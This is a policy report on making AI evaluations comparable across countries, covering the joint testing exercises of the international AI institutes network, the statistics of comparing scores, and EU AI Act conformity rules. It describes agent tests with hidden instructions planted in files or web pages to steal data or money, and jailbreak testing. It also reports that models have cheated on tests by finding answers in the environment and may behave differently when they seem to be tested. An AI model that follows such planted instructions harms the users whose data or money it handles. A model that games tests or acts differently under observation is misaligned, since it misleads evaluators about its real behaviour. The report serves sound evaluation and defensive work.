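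Under the Code, the developer has to reassess the model against its risk tiers. An attacker can run the model thousands of times, and at a success rate of one in 200, 2,000 attempts would yield about ten working attacks. If the risk is unacceptable under the developer's criteria, it cannot release the model until it has better safeguards. If the developer decides that the risk is acceptable, it has to explain its reasoning to the AI Office, which can disagree.

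## Making test results comparable across countries

In the last example, a model wrote a working cyberattack in 6 of 20 attempts. Another institute could test the same model on similar software and report a much higher or lower figure, even if both teams worked carefully. Before governments can rely on each other's results, their institutes have to run tests that match in every way that affects the results, and they need a way to tell real differences from chance.

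### What has to match

To produce comparable results, two institutes first have to measure the same capability. "Good at hacking" could mean finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, or moving through a company's network unnoticed. A model can be strong at one of these and weak at another.

Comparable results also require the same tasks, or tasks of similar difficulty. Evaluators often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. In one of the joint exercises described below, the same model solved about two thirds of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and about a tenth in another, so a hacking score means little without the name of the benchmark.

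A model's instructions and tools also affect its test results. A model that can run programs and read the error messages will solve problems that it could not solve by writing text alone.

Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called capability elicitation. They can reword the prompts, let the model reason for longer or give it more attempts. A team that spends a month on this will probably get better performance from a model than a team that spends an afternoon.

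Finally, the institutes have to score in the same way. A model that succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts has a success rate of 30 percent. But some evaluators count a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance, the score becomes

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent

Both figures are correct. The first describes a typical attempt, and the second describes what a patient attacker would get.

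### Validity and reproducibility

Tests need to be valid as well as comparable across countries. *Best Practice* (July 2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, distinguishes two kinds of test validity.

Construct validity means that an evaluation measures the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, a multiple-choice virology quiz shows whether a model can recall textbook facts, but it may not show whether the model could help someone work out why an experiment keeps failing.

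Test results have external validity if they carry over to the real world. External validity is a particular problem with AI because a model may behave differently when the prompt suggests that it is being tested. In a list of research questions, NIST warns that some AI results "are unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

An evaluation is reproducible if another team can repeat it with the same model, tasks, code and settings and get a consistent result. Reproducibility is the easiest of these properties to check, but also the easiest to overrate, because two institutes can get consistent results from the same flawed test.

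### The Network

Governments began working on these problems together in November 2024, when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute was the first chair. The US Commerce and State departments said at the time that the Network would let members "harmonize approaches" and help avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation.

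The members also agreed on what a good risk assessment looks like. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six properties:

- Actionable: the result can lead directly to mitigations, for example because the assessor set thresholds in advance.
- Transparent: the assessor is as open about methods and results as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow.
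- Comprehensive: the assessment covers a broad range of harms by several methods, including the effects of large-scale use.
- Multistakeholder: experts on the risk in question take part, as do people whom it could affect.
- Iterative: the assessor repeats the work during development and after release.
- Reproducible: the documentation is good enough for an outside evaluator to repeat and check the work.

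According to the European Commission, the AI Office coordinated this statement with Britain. The Code of Practice that followed eight months later also relies on repeated assessment and thresholds set in advance. But the statement lets each member conduct and adapt its assessments to suit its domestic framework, and doesn't commit any member to using a particular test or accepting another member's.

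The Network's purpose has since narrowed. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions. Between July 2025 and February 2026, the Network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the Network in 2026, describes the new focus as the science behind evaluations.

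The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its own name, and the narrower purpose probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member. That purpose also suits harmonisation fairly well, because ten governments are more likely to agree on how to count successful attacks than on how many are acceptable.

### The first exercise: one model, three scores

Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the Network's first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on the same public benchmarks. The benchmarks were already too easy to tell good models apart, but the teams wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model. The table gives the scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

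| Team | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score | Method for reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

In mathematics, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed by more than six points. The teams exchanged code and output logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. After they aligned these settings, the gap between Singapore and the United States almost disappeared.

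On the reading test, the American team's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing material in an answer, was more than nine points above the British team's. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompts. The three teams could document the difference, but debugging would not have removed it because nobody had made a mistake. The basic prompt may be the better test of what an ordinary user will experience, but a government that wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve should prefer the optimised one.

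The US team also ran a benchmark in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test.

### The second exercise: ten languages

The next exercise, completed for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, addressed the language problem. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. They translated about 700 English prompts into the other nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

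The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model graded each answer, and native speakers checked the grades. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but the results were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking.

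The exercise revealed more about the method's faults than about the models' faults. Literal translation left English names and foreign cultural references in the prompts, so a Korean prompt might test something slightly different from its English original. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite. A grader looking for a plain "no" could therefore misread their answers. Most results came from a single run with few human reviewers, so Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative.

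### The third exercise: AI agents

In July 2025 the Network published results from its largest exercise so far, on AI agents. The exercise had two strands, with different leaders, models and tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

| | Leaks of sensitive information and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
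| Led by | Singapore | UK |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Tasks | 156 in each language | 40 in the Cybench benchmark, 79 in Intercode |
| Languages | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu | Not part of the comparison |
| Models tested | A (larger, closed) and B (smaller, open) | E and F (both open) |
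| Attempts | One per task | Ten per task in the standard set-up |
| Scoring | People, compared with two AI judges | Whether the agent found a hidden string of text |

#### Leaks and fraud

The agents worked with simulated tools, such as an email program or a bank account. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, which the agent had to ignore. A third group consisted of harmless requests that were vague or contained a trap, such as a password in the middle of text to be posted online. The agent could pass these by asking for clarification.

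Model A passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46 percent. Model B passed between 14 and 35 percent, with a mean of about 23 percent. These scores are far below those in the second exercise, where some reached 99 percent. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but acting safely seems harder for a model than answering safely.

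An agent could fail a test by doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools, so a pass rate of 46 percent does not mean that the model did harm in the other 54 percent of cases. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The Canadian team found that both models did better in Farsi than in English on tasks with a harmless user, even where there was a hidden malicious instruction. The team attributes this to the models being worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind, including the malicious ones. If so, the apparent safety advantage will shrink as the models' Farsi improves. The French team concluded that evaluators should report the groups of tasks separately, which seems right, since evaluators cannot tell caution from incompetence in a single pass rate.

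The AI judges were not reliable enough to replace people. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so an institute can't correct its judge's scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

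Human scores can also vary. The report gives Model A's English pass rate as 57 percent in the Canadian chapter and 60 percent in the French chapter, perhaps because the teams differed in how they counted cases that nobody could score.

#### Cybersecurity

In the second strand, the three teams first ran the same standard set-up to check that their systems gave consistent results. Each team then changed one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the tools, or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

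Most of the changes made little difference, but the choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68 percent of the Intercode tasks but only about 10 percent of the professional-level tasks in Cybench. Removing one tool had no significant effect overall because the agents found ways around it, though they used many more tokens. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

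Temperature affected only Model E, which performed worse as its output became more random. (The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models.) This makes it hard to set one standard temperature for every model, because a setting that is fair to one can handicap another. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find good settings for each model before the full test.

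Faults in the test environment also caused some failures. The records showed signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or an unresponsive service, in 40 percent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. One prompt told the agent to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused 4 failures in 10 attempts. A stronger model might have worked around the problem, but a government that read only the final score would have blamed the model for some failures that the test caused.

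Differences in prompts changed scores by nearly ten points in the first exercise, in 2024, but had little effect in 2025. Evaluators apparently can't tell beforehand which details of a test will matter, so they have to record all of them.

#### Who took part

The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is missing from the second and third, and neither report gives a reason. Its absence began around the time of the change of administration in Washington. Slides by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, mention that change and the Network's lack of a settled chair between February and July 2025. These facts provide context for the American absence but do not explain it. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten participating countries, one more than either report lists, probably because the Network has ten members.

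The United States stayed in the Network. The cyber teams used a version of Cybench from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025.

The Network's exercises have shown that institutes can find out why their scores differ, but J-AISI, CAISI and the AI Office have not yet done this with each other on the same model. Only one of the three ran tests in each exercise: the American institute in the first, J-AISI in the second and the AI Office in the third. J-AISI's part in the third was to check and score results.

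### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose an institute in Tokyo and one in Washington each gave the same model 100 tasks of the same kind. The Tokyo institute reports that the model solved 70 percent of them, and the Washington institute reports 78 percent.

Each score would have come out a little differently with another 100 tasks. The standard error describes how large such chance variation typically is. For the difference between the two scores, it is

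√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.062, or about 6 points

The observed gap of 8 points is about 1.3 standard errors. If the two set-ups were equivalent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 4 points in Tokyo's favour to 20 in Washington's, so the institutes have learned very little about whether the set-ups are equivalent.

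How many tasks would they need? Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. The first choice puts the number 1.96 into the formula and the second puts in 0.84:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.08² ≈ 470

Each institute would need about 470 tasks to reliably detect a true difference of 8 points. Few of the benchmarks in the joint exercises were that large; Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks.

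It is easier to compare results if both institutes use exactly the same 100 tasks and share the result of each one. Suppose 68 tasks were solved in both places, 20 in neither, 2 only in Tokyo and 10 only in Washington. The totals are still 70 and 78. But if the set-ups were equivalent, the 12 tasks with different results should have split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4 percent of the time. With the task-by-task results, the same totals are fairly good evidence that the set-ups really differ, and the institutes know which 12 tasks' transcripts to read first.

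Showing that two institutes agree is harder than showing that they differ. A gap that could be due to chance does not prove agreement, because a very small test would nearly always produce one. At success rates like these, each institute would need roughly 1,300 separate tasks to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that two equivalent set-ups are within 5 percentage points of each other. A government that wanted to rely on foreign results would need this evidence of agreement.

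#### Which uncertainty to report

The right margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. In the NIST report AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider range, because the benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone might have asked.

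Repeating a test helps much more with estimating how a model performs on the test's own tasks than with estimating how it would perform on similar tasks. In the cyber strand, ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks gave 400 results, but these covered only 40 different tasks. The teams also found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

These calculations cannot correct for a difference in method. In the 2024 reading test, the British and American scores were more than nine points apart, with margins of error below half a point. Adding more questions would have reduced the margins of error but would not have closed the gap.

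### Shared guidance in 2026

The first common guidance started in Washington with NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models that CAISI published on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March.

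*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, praises the draft's structure but objects that it concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. If an agent that solves 70 percent of its tasks fails on the same 30 percent every time, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, but if it fails on different tasks each time, nobody can plan around the failures. The Princeton team tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. This is a strong argument for running every task several times when comparing results across countries, since two institutes can get different results from an unreliable model even when their methods are identical.

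Two weeks after the draft, the Network published a list of points on which its members agreed. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between best-case and typical performance according to the purpose
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
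- write headline findings that a non-specialist can understand
- give estimates of uncertainty and use realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would disagree with any of this. But the Network's members could not agree on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm, and they list this as an open question. The EU is a member, yet its Code of Practice already requires such scenarios.

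American officials present the Network's work as an extension of their own. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. The agreed points, such as the use of margins of error, are not especially American, and European and Japanese members have had no obvious trouble accepting them. But NIST's account shows that the US government regards a shared method as something to export as well as negotiate.

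#### The best practice document

The Network completed its first guidance document for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance builds on the NIST draft, adds detail on elicitation, and addresses third-party evaluators, who don't work for the developer, whether or not they work for a government.

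Much of the advice addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but they may vary the prompts between models to see each model at its best. They should check AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the hosting company and every setting, since the same model can have different capabilities on different hosts. They should also look for cheating, because models have found answers online or in files left in the test environment, and a high score obtained that way doesn't measure the ability being tested.

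If evaluators refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the score will be too high because they have fitted the prompts to those tasks. The Network's *Best Practice* therefore suggests trying out ideas on a handful of tasks, refining the prompts on 70 to 80 percent of them, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent unseen until the final scoring.

This is sound, but by the arithmetic above, an institute would need a benchmark of roughly 1,600 to 2,350 tasks to have 470 left for the final score. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would remain. According to the document, its percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more, so evaluators with large benchmarks can keep more for the final score. Those with small benchmarks have to accept either barely tuned prompts or a very uncertain result.

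Several institutes could build large sets of hidden tasks together and share the cost. NIST has begun a similar program in the United States that tests models on data they have not seen before, starting with models that handle images as well as text (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). A joint program would give every institute the same tasks without letting developers train on them, though the institutes would have to trust each other to keep the tasks secret.

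### What the guidance leaves out, and what the EU requires

The Network limited its document to automated tests of models with existing benchmarks, mostly capability tests. The document does not explain how to build a new evaluation, and it omits several kinds of test that are very important for assessing dangerous capabilities. The last column of the table is a judgement about where each omission matters most for the EU's systemic risks.

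| Left out | What it would tell a government | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Whether a model can carry out a long task with tools | Cyber offence, loss of control |
| Safeguard testing | Whether users can get around a model's protections | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can | Loss of control, harmful manipulation |
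| Human uplift studies | Whether people do better with the model than with, say, an internet search | CBRN weapons |
| Expert assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level | CBRN weapons, cyber offence |
| Interpretation of results | What a score means for the level of risk | All four |

Starting with the simplest tests is practical because new evaluators are likely to run these first, and members with very different budgets can all do them. The advice also applies in part to agents, for which the document refers readers to NIST's draft and other guides. The members intend to work on further practices next, especially for agents.

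According to the Network's *Best Practice*, Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test, such as the wrongly named file in the cyber exercise. An evaluator who followed the Network's advice on logs, debugging and realistic conditions would have a good start on all three requirements.

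But the Code applies these requirements to a much wider set of tests. A company has to evaluate what its model tends to do as well as what it can do, and the Code's suggested methods include red teaming and human uplift studies. The company must also elicit capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and test whether its mitigations work. It then has to turn the results into an estimate of risk, a step the Network left out under "interpretation".

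| | Network's best practice document | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow it | Third-party evaluators, by choice | Signatories with the most advanced models |
| What to test | Mostly capabilities, with existing benchmarks | Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, for each systemic risk |
| How hard to try | Depends on the purpose of the test | At least as hard as a realistic attacker |
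| What to do with the result | Outside its scope | Use it to decide whether the risk is acceptable |
| Who checks | Nobody | The AI Office |

For the model that finds software flaws, an agent test measured the success rate before the developer added protections, and a safeguard test measured the lower rate afterwards. The Network's document does not cover either kind of test, so J-AISI, CAISI and the AI Office could all follow it exactly and still have no agreed way to produce either number.

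## Legal recognition of another country's assessment

A test by J-AISI or CAISI would have no legal effect in the EU unless EU law gave it one, even if it were run exactly as the AI Office would run it. For many high-risk AI systems, though, the location of the assessment hardly matters, because the AI Act lets most providers of stand-alone systems assess their systems themselves. A company in Tokyo can do the whole assessment there and then sell in the EU, as long as it checks against European requirements. Problems arise when the Act requires an outside body to do the assessment, or when a company wants credit for following Japanese or American rules instead.

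### From technical file to CE mark

Providers must complete a conformity assessment before they put a high-risk system on the market, according to VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association. Suppose that the maker of the hiring tool described earlier is Japanese. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, as the annotated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. From December 2027, the company will have to take these steps:

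1. It sets up a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products.
2. It builds the tool to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for customers, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
3. It compiles a technical file that describes the tool's purpose, design, data and test results in enough detail for an authority to judge whether it complies.
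4. It checks its procedures and the file against the Act.
5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
6. It adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

The company also needs a representative in the EU, and it has to repeat the assessment if it changes the tool substantially. Nobody outside the company approves the tool before sale, but national authorities can ask for the file later and take action if it is wrong.

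Other systems may need an outside check in step 4, depending partly on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with official backing. The table follows Article 43 of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex and in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, together with the amendments of July 2026.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Seven of the eight listed areas, including recruitment | The provider |
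| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | An outside body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration authorities or EU institutions, if the system needs an outside check | A public market surveillance authority |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The provider or an outside body, depending on the law for that product |

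The Act calls the outside bodies notified bodies because national authorities vet them and then notify the Commission. These bodies will have more work if the standards are late. Without standards or substitute specifications from the Commission, a biometrics company must use a notified body. So must some manufacturers of regulated products, who can normally skip the outside check if they follow the relevant standards. Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, they can skip it only if they have also applied standards or specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

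The EU was also late in setting up the system for approving notified bodies. As a stopgap, the amendments allow bodies already approved under certain product laws to assess the AI in products covered by those laws, if they have passed checks on matters such as independence and competence. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

### Testing bodies outside the EU

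A shortage of assessors would be a good reason to use foreign ones, and the Act allows this. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, a body in a country outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the requirements for European bodies, such as independence from the companies it assesses, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance".

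This is mutual recognition in the ordinary sense, so Japan's own AI rules would play no part. In the preamble, *Recital 127* links mutual recognition to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization and says that the European Commission should "in particular pursue" mutual recognition agreements.

The EU's mutual recognition agreements with Japan and the United States have no AI annex, and no talks on one appear to be under way. The nearest thing is the promise the EU and the United States made in August 2025 to negotiate on cybersecurity.

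Extending an existing mutual recognition annex to AI would not achieve much. The most successful annexes cover telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, where there is now mostly little for a foreign laboratory to check under the AI Act. Under the July 2026 amendments, a product no longer counts as high-risk if it needs an outside check only because of radio spectrum or interference, with no danger to health or safety.

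Under the amendments, the AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment of a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and must entrust it to notified bodies "designated in accordance with this Regulation". A foreign body authorised under Article 39 does the work of a notified body, but it is unclear whether it would count as one here. If not, an American laboratory could assess a start-up's face recognition system but not one that Google built on its own model.

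### Standards with legal weight

Most of the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a risk management system has to deal with foreseeable risks, but the Act does not specify how to estimate them. Harmonised standards supply these details. A provider that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standards cover unless they can show otherwise. A provider can ignore the standards, but then it has to prove by other means that it complies.

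According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission reviews its substance. The presumption takes effect only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Japanese and American companies can rely on the presumption on the same terms as European ones, so harmonised standards already offer foreign companies a common method, though European bodies write it.

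#### Progress by late 2026

Work on the standards is far behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in its public enquiry could skip the usual formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

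So far there is one such standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July. It covers the quality management system, the first step in the hiring tool example. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month.

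EN 18228 on AI risk management, the most important standard for risk assessment, is among those still unfinished. Finland's standards body collected comments on the draft from May to July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), but Germany's did not close its enquiry until 11 November. The end-of-year target therefore looks very difficult to meet.

The Commission cited EN 18286 about eleven weeks after its announcement. At that speed, a risk management standard published by mid-September 2027 would carry the presumption of conformity when the rules for stand-alone systems start to apply on 2 December. But companies would then have almost no time to redesign anything, so in practice they need the standard much sooner.

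Like the Code of Practice, the draft requires providers to set their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and CEN-CENELEC does not specify acceptable levels. A finished standard would therefore harmonise the procedure across borders, but an authority would still have to examine each provider's criteria to learn how much protection people get.

Outsiders have few ways to follow the work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential. The German edition of the risk management draft costs at least €173.40. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the process becomes more open. Her request concerned accountability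 in Europe, but Japan and the United States would benefit too, since it is hard to align guidance with a text that its drafters can't discuss.

### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. The standard has 38 controls, and an accredited auditor typically issues a certificate for three years and checks the company every year.

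A more fundamental reason is that the certificate covers a company's processes, not its products. Dhiman points out that the standard leaves it to context, contracts or law to determine which risks are too high. An auditor could find that the maker of the hiring tool reviews its products for bias every quarter and has trained its staff well, yet the tool could still reject qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men. The certificate would be accurate, but the company would still have to show that the tool itself meets the Act's requirements.

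No authority in Europe has to accept the certificate itself, but the company should be able to save time by reusing much of the paperwork behind it, such as records of who approves changes, for EN 18286.

The EU could have relied more on international standards. In September 2024, however, the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI had declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, with ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. The committee cited the specific European context. This reason had some merit, because the European risk standard has to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas companies also use international risk standards to protect themselves. But the decision meant that Europe would have a separate standard on risk management, the subject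 on which a common text would have helped most.

#### Japan and the United States in international standards

Japan and the United States both take part in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, where each national delegation has one vote. Japan has used its position to push for common terms. In April 2022, while NIST was drafting the AI RMF, the head of Japan's national committee for SC 42 asked it to keep its vocabulary as compatible as possible with ISO/IEC standards (Sugimura, 2022, *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment*). He also asked whether the AI RMF might refer to six international standards that an EU study had identified as central to the AI Act. These included ISO/IEC 42001 and the international standard on AI risk management. If all three jurisdictions had built on those six standards, much of the later work on crosswalks might have been unnecessary.

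NIST also favoured shared texts in its 2024 plan for global work on AI standards. It considered several subjects ready for standardisation, including terminology, testing methods and incident response plans. It thought others, such as explaining how a model reaches its outputs, needed more science first.

#### Should safety institutes write standards?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes should help develop these standards because they have technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries, and enough standing to bring companies and researchers together. The paper also finds serious weaknesses in the ISO/IEC process. The AI committee, SC 42, waits for its members to propose a project, works slowly, and typically revises a standard every five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

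The paper compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including Japan, the US and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
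| The worldwide membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The Network's guidance of July 2026 is some evidence for the first row, since ten like-minded members produced a usable text within two years of the Network's launch. But the guidance covers measurement, not safety thresholds, which would require the members to agree on what is too dangerous. CAISI's instruction to guard against foreign regulation makes such agreement much less likely than it seemed in 2024.

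Staff time is another problem, because J-AISI has about 30 people and standards committees can occupy experts for years. J-AISI would probably do better to contribute test methods that others can turn into standards than to send delegates to every meeting.

Guidance from the institutes would also have no automatic effect under the AI Act, because only CEN, CENELEC and their telecoms counterpart ETSI can write harmonised standards. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. Developers have less certainty as a result, but the institutes can still propose methods before the EU settles on its own.

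### General-purpose models

A developer of a general-purpose model does not need a notified body or a CE mark, so it receives no certificate that Japan or the United States could recognise. Article 39 therefore does not apply.

The Code of Practice partly fills the gap. The Commission presents it as comparable to harmonised standards, but it is legally weaker. The amendments of July 2026 state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it cannot require the AI Office to presume that it complies.

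The Act does not forbid the AI Office from using a CAISI or J-AISI test of these models as evidence, but it does not oblige the office to accept the result.

The easiest route is through the developer. A developer that has signed the Code must have independent outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security. None of these requirements seems to exclude a foreign government institute.

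For the model that finds software flaws, the developer could therefore include a CAISI cyber test in its report to the AI Office. It would need CAISI's permission to share the details, which could be hard to get now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and the US government classifies some cyber testing. The AI Office would learn very little from a bare statement that CAISI had tested the model. Secrecy is less of an obstacle with J-AISI, but its ability to test the most advanced models is still limited.

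A foreign test would not relieve the developer of responsibility either. If CAISI missed something, the developer would still have to answer to the European Commission for it. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign clear roles for managing systemic risk, including one for assurance, which means checking that the company's risk management is adequate.

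The AI Office could also commission a test itself. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, but they must have no compromising ties to AI providers. The July 2026 amendments added a similar power to appoint outside experts and auditors for the AI systems the Office supervises.

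Both institutes could have their independence questioned. J-AISI borrows staff from private companies, while CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers and is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. This doesn't show that their tests are biased, but a developer facing a large fine would have a strong reason to challenge the evidence in court, and a critic might do the same if the evidence favoured the developer. The AI Office would be wise to repeat the decisive part of any foreign test before basing a formal decision on it.

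The AI Office can be less strict about foreign test results at an earlier stage. If J-AISI reported that a model's safeguards were weak in Japanese, the AI Office could ask the developer about it the next day and demand documents if the answer was poor. Foreign tests are probably most useful as a reason to look more closely. This kind of recognition has a drawback for the developer, because a bad result abroad can start an inquiry in Europe but a good one cannot prevent it.

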